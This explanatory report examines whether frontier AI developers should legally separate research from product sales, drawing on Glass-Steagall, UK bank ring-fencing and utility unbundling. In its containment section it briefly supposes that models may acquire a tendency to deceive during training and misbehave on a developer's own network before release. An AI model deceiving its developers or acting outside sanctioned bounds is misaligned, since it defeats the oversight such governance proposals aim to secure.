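# Separating frontier AI research from commercial products: what bank ring-fencing and AI company cases show

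## What ring-fencing is and what it would separate in an AI company

Ring-fencing is a legal technique for protecting one part of a business from the risks of another by putting some activities in a separate company within the same corporate group and limiting that company's dealings with the rest of the group. Regulators have applied it mainly to banks and to utilities such as electricity suppliers. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do research on models whose abilities nobody fully knows in advance, and they also sell services based on those models to the public. Whether the law should make them put the research in one company and the products in another is an open policy question, and much of the relevant experience comes from banking.

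Ring-fencing is a form of structural separation, a family of rules that ranges from requiring separate accounts to requiring separate owners. In *Ring-Fencing* (2013), the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who advised the commission behind the British bank ring-fence, defined it broadly as taking a firm apart in law so that risk is smaller and better allocated. The definition does not specify who should bear the risk afterwards, which varies between ring-fences.

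### A bank with and without a fence

A hypothetical bank holds people's salaries and savings, lends on mortgages, and trades in financial markets for profit. It has £10 billion of shareholders' money to absorb losses across all its business. If its traders lose £12 billion, the whole bank becomes insolvent, including the part that provides current accounts. The government then has to choose between rescuing the entire bank, including the trading business, and letting customers' payment cards stop working.

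Now suppose the law had required the group to hold the accounts and mortgages in one subsidiary, with £6 billion of its own capital, and the trading in another, with £4 billion. The same loss wipes out the trading subsidiary and leaves its creditors £8 billion short. Those creditors have no claim on the retail subsidiary, which opens the next morning with its £6 billion intact. The Bank of England's *What is ring-fencing?* describes the aim similarly, saying that people need their everyday banking services in good times and bad.

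Putting the retail bank in a separate company would not have been enough, because a retail company that had lent the traders £7 billion would still have been exposed to the loss. The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011), the basis for the ring-fence in force in the United Kingdom since 2019, therefore recommended that the retail subsidiary meet its capital requirements on its own, deal with its sister companies as it would with strangers, and normally have a board with a majority of independent directors. The commission considered breaking up the banking groups but decided against it. Within one group, the parent could still put money into a retail bank in trouble, and the companies could share expertise, some systems and a brand.

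Any such rule needs a boundary, the legal line that determines which activities, models or firms fall on which side. Gambacorta and van Rixtel (2013), in *Structural bank regulation initiatives*, distinguished where the line falls from how thick it is. A badly placed line encourages regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to escape the rule while leaving its risk much the same. The two economists worried that risky trading would move to firms outside bank supervision. A thin line encourages implicit support, in which a parent rescues a legally separate company it had no duty to rescue, often to protect its own reputation. French legislators tried to weaken that temptation in 2013 with a law that requires a bank's trading subsidiary to use a different commercial name from its parent's, as Lehmann (2014) explained in *Volcker Rule, Ring-Fencing or Separation of Bank Activities*.

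### Degrees of separation

Energy regulators use separation, which they call "unbundling", to deal with a company that owns the only power lines and also sells electricity over them in competition with others. The Florence School of Regulation's *Unbundling in the European electricity and gas sectors* sets out the degrees of unbundling from weakest to strongest. For an AI company with a research entity that trains and tests the most capable models and a product entity that sells AI services, the main degrees are as follows.

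| Degree | What the law requires | What it would mean in an AI company | What stays joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Separate books for each activity | Separate figures for model research and for sales | Managers, staff, debts and owners |
| Separate management | Units that decide independently, often with limits on sharing information | A research division that does not answer to the head of sales | Debts and owners |
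| Separate subsidiary | A legal entity for each activity | A research entity and a product entity under one parent | The parent's interest in the profits of both |
| Separate owner | No common ownership | Two unrelated companies that deal by contract | Whatever the contracts tie together |

A ring-fence belongs in the third row, with added limits on dealings inside the group. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities for Competition* (2001) was critical of every measure short of separate ownership or independent control. It concluded that separate accounts, divisions or subsidiaries do not change a monopolist's incentive or ability to squeeze its rivals, though the information they produce helps a regulator police the firm by other means. The OECD used the word "structural" only for measures that do change the owner's incentives. Even separate ownership can fall short, because a long-term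 contract between two companies can have much the same effect as a merger.

That verdict applies only partly to banks. The OECD was asking whether an owner would still want to misuse its position, and a subsidiary does not remove that motive. The question in the bank example is who pays after a loss, and a subsidiary does help there because creditors of one company cannot collect from the other.

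An option between a subsidiary and a separate owner is for the original firm to keep the assets while an independent body runs them. This largely removes the firm's ability to misuse them. The OECD found it most useful where the work is straightforward and leaves little room for innovation or investment, since the independent body may have no profit motive to do either well. Frontier AI research is complex and leaves a lot of room for both.

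Legislators can also require different degrees of separation within one industry. By default, European Union law requires separate owners for the long-distance transmission of electricity and gas, but only a separate legal entity for local distribution. Distributors with fewer than 100,000 customers need only separate accounts and management.

### How a frontier AI company works

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms produce them.

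The work begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a very large neural network repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that represents nearly the entire internet. This produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Further training, or post-training, then shapes how the model behaves and adds to what it can do. Developers show it examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. This stage used to take roughly 1 per cent of the computing budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent, and that many expected the share to rise. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its lead in mathematics and coding to this kind of training.

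Staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do and how it behaves, both during and after training. The developer then usually deploys the model internally, which means using it for its own work without offering it to outsiders. This work includes AI research, where the model writes code, runs experiments and helps to build its successor. Outsiders see little of this stage. In August 2026 the US advocacy group ARI (2026) asked for federal visibility into internally deployed models and the growing automation of AI research.

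Releasing a model to customers is a separate decision, and release can come much later or not at all. In June 2026, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the US government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Once a model is on sale, subscriptions and usage fees help pay for the next training run, along with investors' money.

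The most obvious place for a legal split is just before release. The research entity would train, test and use the model, and the product entity would receive a finished version to sell. A split between pretraining and further training would divide the work that makes a model capable, though the boundary looks clear on paper. A third option is to split before internal deployment, so that only the research entity within the group could use an unreleased model.

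Wherever the company is divided, the research entity would have to give the product entity a model or its capabilities, or the product entity would have nothing to sell. The research entity could hand over the model's weights. It could also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to transfer capabilities without copying the weights. The product entity would send money back, and might also send records of how customers use the product.

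### Three purposes

People can want such a cut for quite different reasons, and a rule that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

*Customer protection*, the purpose closest to the bank example, means shielding customers and essential services from losses or failures on the risky side. Businesses and public offices rely daily on models they rent from companies that are also risking enormous sums on training runs that may never pay off. The think tank New Consensus compares the disorderly failure of a major AI provider to the collapse of a major bank, since it would cut off digital infrastructure that public services increasingly depend on, much as a bank collapse cuts off credit. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, warns that trillions of dollars of AI investment could set off an economy-wide crash. A product entity with its own capital, its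 own computing contracts and a lawful copy of the weights could keep serving customers while the research entity went through bankruptcy.

The value of ring-fencing a service depends on whether its customers could go elsewhere. Schwarcz thought the case for ring-fencing a water or power company was much stronger than the case for a bank, because a utility is usually a monopoly, while other banks can step in for a failed one. AI customers can choose among several suppliers, but switching takes work, and a crash that hit all the developers at once would take away the alternatives.

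*Commercial insulation* means shielding decisions about research and safety from pressure to sell. People who judge whether a model is safe enough have a reason to conclude that it is if their budget, bonuses and the value of their shares depend on its launch. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that much safety research takes place inside organisations built to advance capability, where commercial or geopolitical incentives can press teams to compromise. It proposes moving safety work to companies that do no capability research, so a research entity that housed both would not satisfy the proposal. Gambacorta and van Rixtel make a similar argument about banks, that separation stops the aggressive risk culture of trading from spreading to ordinary banking.

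The OECD's scepticism about subsidiaries applies most strongly when the aim is to insulate research from commercial pressure. A parent that owns both companies still wants the revenue, and it can appoint the research entity's directors and set its budget. Such insulation therefore seems to require either a separate owner or unusually strong limits on what the parent may decide.

*Containment* means keeping dangerous models from reaching or acting on the outside world. The best argument for it concerns timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if models develop dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, they will probably do so during training, when those properties are hardest to detect. A rule that takes effect at release comes too late if the model has already misbehaved on the developer's own network or a thief has already copied the weights. On this view, it is better to train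 and first test models somewhere with few outside connections, strict security and no paying customers.

Company law provides none of those conditions. Files can move between subsidiaries as easily as within a single company, so a ring-fence meant for containment would also need technical and physical requirements.

British ring-fencing encloses people's deposits because the law is meant to protect them, whereas an AI version would enclose the research because it is dangerous. The French and German banking laws of 2013, which Lehmann contrasts with the British approach, also fence off the risky activities, by moving them into a subsidiary.

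### The lines that existing proposals draw

There are many proposals to split up the AI industry, but most would divide it somewhere other than between frontier research and commercial products. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a white paper on what the US Congress should do if the investment boom collapses, proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would separate algorithms from data centres. It is named after the 1933 American law that separated commercial from investment banking. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) starts from market concentration at and across the layers of the AI supply chain. Concern about market power leads naturally to separating suppliers from the firms that depend on them, which can leave a laboratory and its chatbot in the same company.

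Other proposals address dangerous research without changing company structure. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists kinds of research that would advance frontier capabilities, so that governments can prevent them rather than house them safely. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes a plan by Hassabis for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The leading laboratories would pay for the body, which would decide which models count as frontier models and test them.

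A brief search found no detailed rule for separating frontier research from commercial products that sets out which activities go on each side, what may pass between them and who checks. The closest proposal it found is in a list of possible splits in the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. Alongside keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models and chip designers out of AI developers, the institute suggests barring companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) from other AI markets. That might stop a developer from selling, say, a legal research tool built on its own model, but the same company could still train the model and sell access to it.

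## The Glass-Steagall Act: banks and securities firms kept apart, 1933 to 1999

The phrase "Glass-Steagall for AI" alludes to four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, which the US Congress passed after three years of bank failures. The sections are named after Senator Carter Glass and Representative Henry Steagall. They went further than a ring-fence because they forbade common ownership of the businesses they separated.

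One of those businesses was commercial banking, which means taking deposits and making loans. The other was investment banking, in which securities firms underwrite new shares and bonds, buying them from the issuing company or government and reselling them to investors. Securities firms also deal in existing shares and bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a history written for members of Congress, gives the original wording of the four sections, which divided the work as follows.

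| Section | What it forbade | What it allowed | After 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Banks underwriting securities or dealing in them for their own profit | Trades on customers' orders; US government bonds and general state and city bonds without limit; some other investments within limits | In force |
| 20 | Banks having an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities business | Affiliates that did some securities business | Repealed |
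| 21 | Securities firms taking deposits "to any extent whatever" | Almost any other way of raising and lending money | In force |
| 32 | Banks sharing directors or officers with firms primarily in securities business | Exceptions that the Federal Reserve permitted | Repealed |

The best-known firm split by the Act was J.P. Morgan & Co., which had done both banking and securities business. It kept the banking business, and some of its partners left to found a securities firm, Morgan Stanley, with its own board, officers and managers. But together the two firms could still do everything the old one had done. A bank could make a loan and sell it to a securities firm, which could sell it on to investors. The law also didn't limit how large either firm could grow.

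### The case against the banks, and later tests of it

Congress acted on the Pecora investigation, a Senate inquiry named after its chief counsel, Ferdinand Pecora. Its report accused commercial banks of using securities affiliates to speculate in the banks' own shares. Depositors who asked their bank for impartial advice ended up with the affiliate, which unloaded its own holdings on them. The report also criticized excessive pay for bank officers who worked on securities deals.

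In *Prelude to Glass-Steagall*, Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor who wants a new Glass-Steagall Act, describes how National City Bank and Chase National Bank used misleading prospectuses and high-pressure tactics to sell hazardous foreign bonds to small investors, including their own depositors. He writes that both banks also made unsound loans to support their affiliates' business. They were the country's two largest commercial banks, and the FDIC's *Historical Background* notes that a substantial part of the Senate hearings dealt with them. There was much less evidence about the rest of the industry.

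The critics claimed that the securities business had caused banks to fail. They also claimed that banks which both made loans and underwrote securities had sold bad ones to the public.

The economist Eugene White examined the first in *Before the Glass-Steagall Act* (1986), a study of national banks' investment banking. The failure rates usually cited, which Michel (2016) repeats in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, compare national banks between 1930 and 1933. Over that period, 26.3 per cent of all national banks failed, compared with 6.5 per cent, or four banks, of the 62 that had securities affiliates in 1929, and 7.6 per cent, or eleven banks, of the 145 with large bond operations.

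Those raw rates do not show that securities business made a bank safer, because banks with securities affiliates tended to be large, and small banks often lacked assets that the Federal Reserve would accept as security for an emergency loan. But the rates do make it hard to believe that the affiliates were a main cause of the failures. A Federal Reserve study that Senator Glass received before the Act passed supports the same conclusion. Michel recounts that it examined 105 banks that had suspended operations in 1931 and found bond losses to be the primary cause in six and an important contributing cause in four. Poor and dishonest lending caused most of the damage. Michel was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, but the Federal Reserve's figures predate his argument by decades.

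Kroszner and Rajan (1994) tested the second claim in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* by comparing securities that commercial banks had underwritten before the Act with securities from independent investment banks. A bank that lends to a company knows early when the company is in trouble. It could then help the company sell bonds to the public and use the proceeds to get its own loan repaid. If this had been common, the banks' issues should have performed worse than comparable issues from firms that did no lending. They found that, among issues sold between 1921 and 1929, the banks' issues performed better. They concluded that investors had allowed for the conflict of interest, and that this limited what the banks' affiliates could sell.

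This finding is about averages, so it is compatible with everything Wilmarth says about National City and Chase. But it weakens the case for generalizing from those two notorious banks to the whole industry.

A follow-up study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan 1995), bears more directly on ring-fencing. It compared banks that underwrote securities through an internal department in the 1920s with those that used a separately incorporated affiliate with its own capital. The internal departments got lower prices, even though their issues seemed to be of higher quality. The paper's explanation was that investors trusted an underwriter more when it was more separate from the bank's lending business. The market thus rewarded banks for setting up affiliates, and banks moved strongly towards them during the decade. Regulation did not seem to explain the move.

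The reward came from buyers who risked their own money and could pay less when they were suspicious. An AI company's customers might similarly pay more for a model that an independent research entity had tested. But people harmed by a model they never bought can't respond by paying less for it, so this market pressure would do little for containment.

The separation is also hard to credit for the drop in bank runs. Runs by depositors became far rarer after 1933, but the same Banking Act created federal deposit insurance, which removed most depositors' reason to run. The Congressional Research Service considers insurance the more direct explanation but acknowledges that the effects of two changes made in one law are hard to tell apart.

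### How "engaged principally" lost its force

The first pressure to loosen the separation came from the market. Another part of the 1933 law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When inflation pushed market rates far above the cap in the 1970s, savers moved their money to money market funds, which worked much like bank accounts but were offered by securities firms. Companies found they could borrow more cheaply by selling short-term debt, called commercial paper, to investors. Banks were losing both deposits and loans, and they asked their regulators for permission to enter these markets.

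Courts made it easier for the regulators to agree. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped banks from offering a product that resembled a mutual fund. It worried, among other things, that a bank might feel pressure to rescue a failing fund, a danger now known as implicit support. But the Court also said that judges should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the law, and it faulted the bank regulator for offering none. In response, regulators began to write long legal opinions, and courts upheld most of them. By 1994 banks could deal in contracts whose value depended on share prices, although they could not invest in the shares themselves. The economist Robert Litan complained in *Reuniting Investment and Commercial Banking* that lawyers had created "virtually a cottage industry" in finding and exploiting loopholes.

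The most important loophole was in section 20. A bank could not have an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities business, but Congress did not specify how much business that was. It used different expressions in two other sections, "engaged" in section 21 and "primarily engaged" in section 32, and did not define those either.

By 1987 several of the largest banking groups had asked to underwrite commercial paper, mortgage-backed securities and certain city bonds through subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve had to decide what "principally" meant. Reading it as "chiefly" would let a subsidiary do almost half its business in forbidden securities, while "substantially" would set a much lower limit. The Federal Reserve chose the stricter meaning and set the limit at 5 to 10 per cent of the subsidiary's gross revenue, starting at 5. In April 1987 the governors approved the first applications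 by three votes to two.

Securities firms and banks both sued over the limit, the firms arguing that it was too loose and the banks that it was too tight. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit called the phrase "intrinsically ambiguous" and upheld the Federal Reserve's reading as reasonable. But it struck down a second limit, on each subsidiary's share of the market, because the size of the market had no bearing on the risk to the bank.

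The outcome also depended on what "securities" meant in section 20. The Federal Reserve held that the word covered only securities that banks could not handle themselves, and the court agreed. Revenue from US government bonds therefore did not count towards the limit, but it did count towards the total revenue used to calculate the limit.

Suppose a subsidiary earned $900 million a year from government bonds and other permitted business. Under a 5 per cent limit, it could earn about $47 million from forbidden securities. At 10 per cent it could earn $100 million, and at 25 per cent, $300 million. It could also raise the dollar amount allowed by trading more government bonds. A law that barred frontier research from any group "engaged principally" in selling AI would have the same weakness. Google could stay below almost any percentage limit because its advertising revenue is far larger than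 its AI sales.

The Federal Reserve then loosened the limit in steps, which its *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) describes. In 1989 it raised the limit to 10 per cent and allowed five banking groups to underwrite all kinds of corporate debt and shares. In 1993 it let subsidiaries adjust the calculation for changes in interest rates, and in 1996 it reclassified the interest on most highly rated debt as permitted revenue. That December it announced a limit of 25 per cent, effective from March 1997. By then 41 subsidiaries had authority to do business closed to their affiliated banks.

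The Federal Reserve Board justified the last step by arguing that 10 per cent had become too strict. Shares and low-rated bonds earned higher fees than the securities it had approved in 1987, so the same amount of activity used up more of the allowance. The Board accepted that the higher fees partly paid for higher risk, but said that revenue was still higher after losses. In effect, the move into riskier securities became a reason to allow more of them. The Board also said that it could not base the percentage on risk. Even a finding that affiliation posed "extreme risks" would not have let it lower the section 20 limit to zero, because the statute's only test was whether securities were a principal activity.

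Congress did not vote on any of these limits. It intervened once, in August 1987, with a moratorium on new approvals that expired in March 1988. Securities firms warned in 1996 that raising the limit would remove the banks' reason to support a reform bill, because the rule change would already give the banks much of what they wanted. The Federal Reserve replied that it had put off reviewing the limit because it hoped Congress would act first.

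In *Tear Down This Wall*, Zywicki (2026) discusses a related American rule that separates banks from commercial companies such as retailers. He concludes that trying to force consumer demand into legal categories is a losing battle, and would regulate conduct instead. The history of section 20 supports him up to a point. But a different rule, the interest cap, did much of the early damage by driving savers away from banks. The weakness of section 20 also owed a good deal to its drafting, since section 21, which included the words "to any extent whatever", gave regulators far less room.

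The final push came in April 1998, when Citicorp, which owned one of the largest American banks, agreed to merge with Travelers, a group with large insurance businesses and the securities firm Salomon Smith Barney. The law gave a new banking group two years, with possible extensions, to dispose of businesses it could not keep. The merged company, Citigroup, could therefore start out with its insurance businesses and lobby to change the law before the deadline.

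The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed sections 20 and 32, so banks and securities firms could now have the same parent and the same directors. Sections 16 and 21 stayed, so a bank still could not underwrite most securities itself and a securities firm still could not take deposits. Older rules limiting transactions between a bank and its affiliates also remained in force. Together, the remaining rules gave the United States something close to a ring-fence.

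### Whether repeal caused the 2008 crisis

Less than ten years later the American financial system came close to collapse, and the repeal became a political issue. In 2016 both main parties called for the Act's return in their election platforms, as McDonald (2016) noted in a paper sceptical of the idea.

One argument against blaming repeal is that Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both failed, were investment banks that had never affiliated with a large commercial bank, so they could have existed in much the same form under the 1933 rules. The losses began in mortgages, which commercial banks had always been free to make and keep. Both before and after 1999, Section 16 restricted banks' purchases of mortgage securities not backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The original Act did not stop non-bank lenders from making bad loans and selling them to investment banks,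 or investment banks from packaging those loans for pension funds. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the erosion and repeal of the affiliation rules were "probably not the primary cause" of the boom and bust.

Separation might also have made the rescue harder. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, later argued that under the old law JPMorgan could not have bought Bear Stearns.

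Wilmarth sees the same events as the result of a longer process. He argued in Fortune in 2020 that regulators had opened loopholes in the 1980s and 1990s, and that universal banks and shadow banks then came to dominate finance. Universal banks combined banking with securities business, while shadow banks offered bank-like products without being banks. He said both played leading roles in the subprime lending boom, and that the government ended up protecting nearly the whole financial system. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the federal deposit insurer, argued in 2013 that repeal had let the win-lose culture of securities firms displace the caution of commercial bankers, an argument similar to the case for insulating AI research from commercial pressure.

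There is some evidence for that side. A European Central Bank study found that securities issued through universal banks defaulted significantly more often than those issued through independent securities firms, the opposite of what Kroszner and Rajan found for the 1920s. The study found no sign of the self-dealing that Pecora had condemned. Its explanation was that the banks, as newcomers trying to win market share, had underestimated the risk of default and loosened their standards. A strictly enforced section 20 would have kept those newcomers out, but other firms might have entered and behaved just as aggressively.

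Comparisons between countries do not settle whether separating banks from securities firms makes a financial system more stable. Canada never separated its banks in the American way, and it had less financial instability than the United States in both the 1930s and 2008. But in the 1990s, several European and emerging economies with widely differing rules had banking crises.

The evidence shows that the crisis could have happened without the repeal, since its main ingredients were legal even before it. The evidence cannot show how large the mortgage boom of the 2000s would have been if an intact section 20 had kept banks and securities firms from forming conglomerates. Wilmarth's proposed remedy suggests that restoring the 1933 Act would not be enough. He would separate banks from the securities business again, and would also forbid non-banks to offer money market funds, commercial paper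 and other short-term substitutes for deposits, which the Act allowed.

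## The UK ring-fence around retail banking since 2019

Britain deliberately ring-fenced retail banking to protect customers, whereas the United States ended up with something close to a ring-fence almost by accident after the 1999 repeal of parts of the Glass-Steagall Act. The Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist Sir John Vickers, recommended the British ring-fence in September 2011. Parliament legislated for it in 2013, and the Treasury settled much of the detail in two orders in 2014. The rules took full effect on 1 January 2019, the deadline for banks to reorganise.

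### How the rules divide a bank

The law applies to banking groups that hold more than £35 billion of core deposits, which are deposits from individuals and small businesses. The threshold was £25 billion until the Treasury raised it in February 2025. According to HM Treasury's review of the regime, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (May 2026), five groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, NatWest and Santander.

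The threshold gives a bank just below it a reason to stop growing. In June 2020 Goldman Sachs closed its British savings account, Marcus, to new customers as its deposits approached the limit. Some of the five groups complain that smaller rivals can fund investment banking with deposits while they cannot. Since 2025 a bank above the threshold has been able to stay outside the regime if its trading assets are worth less than 10 per cent of its tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, and it does not belong to a group that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

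Only one activity has to be inside the ring-fence. *CP10/26* (2026), a consultation paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines it as taking core deposits, together with the payment services and overdrafts that come with an account. The main activity that has to stay outside is dealing in investments as principal, which means trading with the bank's own money at its own risk. Exceptions allow hedging and selling customers simple derivatives, such as a contract that fixes an exchange rate in advance.

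Most ordinary lending can go on either side, so each banking group chose its own split. Lloyds and NatWest put most of their business inside the ring-fence. Barclays and HSBC, which have large investment banks and international operations, left most of theirs outside.

The rules also forbid most exposures to other financial institutions, with exceptions that include building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their customers) and other groups' ring-fenced banks. Because this prohibition depends on who the borrower is, it has some odd results. A ring-fenced bank may be unable to lend to an independent firm that offers a service the bank itself provides. It can also deal with the investment bank in its own group but not with those of other groups.

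The retail bank has to deal with the rest of its group at arm's length, on the terms that two unrelated companies would agree. Otherwise a parent could take money out of the retail bank by, for example, making it overpay for a service. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that normal terms make it easier for an outside supplier to take over a contract and make the retail bank's own finances easier to see. If the retail bank lends to the rest of the group, it has to hold capital against the loan as it would for any other borrower.

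The ring-fenced bank also has to meet capital and liquidity requirements on its own, and independent directors must make up at least half of its board, excluding the chair. It can't become liable for the pensions of staff elsewhere in the group. But the Bank of England requires large subsidiaries to hold only 75 to 90 per cent of the resources a standalone firm would need to absorb losses and rebuild its capital if it failed. A ring-fenced bank in serious trouble might still need its parent for the rest.

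### Evidence from ordinary times

Economists had reasons to think the ring-fence could make retail banks either safer or riskier. A retail bank would no longer bear trading losses, but it would also lose the trading income that can help when loans go bad, and its business would depend heavily on one country's economy. Its managers might also take more risk with the business they had left.

In *The Ring-Fencing Bonus*, Thanassoulis, Erten and Neamtu (2022) studied the interest that other firms charged ring-fenced groups in the repo market. In a repo, the borrower sells government bonds and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference in price is the interest, and lenders charge more when they worry about the borrower.

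The study used the Bank of England's confidential records of nearly all such trades in sterling from September 2016 to November 2021. Because a pension fund or money market fund often deals with several banks within a short time, the economists could compare the rates that the same client charged a ring-fenced group and another bank on the same day. They also adjusted for the length of the loan, the extra collateral the lender demanded and lasting differences between banks.

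Ring-fenced groups paid 0.85 basis points (0.0085 percentage points) less interest on overnight loans, a saving of about £230 a night on £1 billion. The discount was roughly 2.5 per cent of the interest, and it grew during the Covid-19 crisis.

Thanassoulis and colleagues favour the explanation that lenders charged less because they thought the groups were safer, since measures of each bank's own risk account for the discount. The other possibility is that lenders decided no government would let a ring-fenced bank fail, in which case the fence would have strengthened the guarantee it was supposed to weaken. The researchers traced the discount to the ring-fenced subsidiaries and found no meaningful rise in borrowing costs for the others, so the fence does not seem to have simply moved risk across the group.

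The discount is evidence about what lenders believed, but it is small and comes from some of the safest loans in finance, since the lender keeps the government bonds if the borrower doesn't pay. It was also seen in only a handful of groups. Lenders can also be wrong, as in early 2007, when banks could borrow from one another very cheaply a few months before the financial crisis began.

The same study found that ring-fenced groups charged more when lending cash. The economists interpreted this as greater caution. Higher costs could also explain it, because a divided group can no longer offset one subsidiary's trades against another's as easily.

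Ring-fencing also stopped investment banks from using their group's retail deposits, which left the retail banks with more to lend. Before the separation, a group could use this money throughout its business. Between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks around 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing in wholesale markets, according to research that HM Treasury cites. That difference is worth about £7 million a year on £1 billion of deposits.

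In *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, Chavaz and Elliott (2026) traced where the money went. Some banks had to reorganise far more than others, and the reform's effect on a loan depended on the loan's start date and maturity. The economists used these differences to separate the effect of the ring-fence from other changes in the market.

The study found that the affected banking groups moved into mortgages. Households could borrow more cheaply, but large banks gained a bigger share of the mortgage market. Smaller banks lost market share and turned to riskier mortgages that paid better. Outside the ring-fence, the affected groups cut back on syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to a large company.

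Some of the risk therefore appeared in banks that the law does not cover. Chavaz and Elliott conclude that separation does not clearly make the whole banking system more stable, and they doubt that it makes the system less dependent on the largest banks. Their results concern normal times, so a large enough benefit in a crisis could still outweigh these effects.

A ring-fence in an AI company would probably also redirect money. If the product entity could fund research only on commercial terms, the research entity would depend more on outside investors. The product entity might use its spare cash to cut prices to levels that smaller rivals could not match.

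### The Skeoch review

The law required the government to commission an independent review within two years of ring-fencing taking effect. A panel led by Sir Keith Skeoch, a former chief executive of a large asset manager, reported in March 2022. It found that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient and given supervisors a better view of them, and it found no circumvention of the rules. These findings are encouraging, but three years is a short time to judge by. The American separation had been in place for about four decades before market changes gave banks a strong reason to challenge it.

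The panel wanted to keep the ring-fence but said it was too rigid. Most of the rules were in legislation, so the regulator could rarely adapt them to a particular bank. Geographic restrictions, for example, limited banks' ability to serve British customers operating abroad, according to *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (Stockwood, 2026), a Treasury minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords.

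Even agreed changes took a long time. HM Treasury's *Aligning the ring fencing and resolution regimes* records that the government announced its plan for a £35 billion threshold in December 2022; the new threshold took effect in February 2025. An AI rule with numerical thresholds set in legislation could become outdated much faster, because the cost and capability of frontier models change far more in two years than British bank deposits do.

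There is also a dispute about what the fence has added to other reforms. Since the crisis, Britain has developed a resolution regime that lets the Bank of England take control of a failing bank, impose losses on its shareholders and many of its creditors, and keep its essential services running. These powers cover the whole banking group, on both sides of the fence.

In July 2026 the Conservative opposition used the Skeoch report to argue for abolishing ring-fencing, according to a transcript of the House of Lords debate (Westminster Brief, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The party's speaker said the Skeoch panel had put the annual cost to British banks at about £1.5 billion, from running separate companies, duplicating their governance and paying more for funding outside the fence. The speaker also said the panel had credited the resolution regime, not ring-fencing, with reducing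 the government's implicit guarantee of the banks. Another peer replied that Skeoch had still recommended keeping the fence, in a review that a Conservative government had commissioned.

### How it might perform in a failure

None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so the ring-fence has not yet been tested in the event it was built for, when a ring-fenced bank must keep operating after its sister company collapses.

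Separation can cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the traders at the hypothetical bank with £10 billion of capital lose £5 billion instead of £12 billion. As a single company, the bank survives with half its capital. If the law has split it into a retail bank with £6 billion and a trading company with £4 billion, the trading company fails and leaves its creditors £1 billion short. The parent could step in, but it would have no duty to. Retail customers are safer than before, but the trading company's creditors are worse off, and if they include other banks, the loss can spread.

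Economists call this spread contagion. Marco Bardoscia and Raymond Ka-Kay Pang studied it in the Bank of England working paper *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (2023), using a model of banks that have lent to one another. In the model, a bank marks down its loans when a borrower looks less creditworthy, so losses can spread before anyone has missed a payment. Separation replaces one borrower with two, each with its own capital and lenders. Who gains and who loses depends on how the group divides its capital and who has lent to each part. Britain bans ring-fenced banks from lending to other groups' investment banks, which should help to keep such losses away from ring-fenced banks but does not protect anyone else.

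Critics also point out that many of the British banks that failed in the last crisis failed because of ordinary lending. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied on short-term borrowing in wholesale markets and got into trouble when it could no longer get that funding in 2007. Bradford & Bingley specialised in mortgages for landlords. HBOS lost heavily on loans to companies, many in commercial property. A ring-fenced bank could make all of those loans today. Royal Bank of Scotland is a more mixed case, since it had large losses in its investment bank as well as bad loans and a disastrous takeover.

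Supporters of ring-fencing reply that it was only part of a package. The 2011 commission also wanted large ring-fenced banks to hold equity worth at least 10 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 7 per cent under the new international standard. Risk-weighting counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The extra capital was meant to absorb losses on the bank's own loans, while the fence protected it from losses elsewhere in the group. If a ring-fenced bank did fail through bad lending, the authorities would also find it easier to take over than a bank combined with a global trading business.

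This is a good answer to the claim that the fence is pointless, but it also limits how much of the benefit can be attributed to the fence, because a government can raise capital requirements without separating retail banking from the rest of a bank. In 2008 a fence would have mattered most at Royal Bank of Scotland and hardly at all at Northern Rock. Similarly, an AI ring-fence could protect customers from the cost of a failed training run, but not from a fault in the model they were already using.

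### The exemption for Silicon Valley Bank UK

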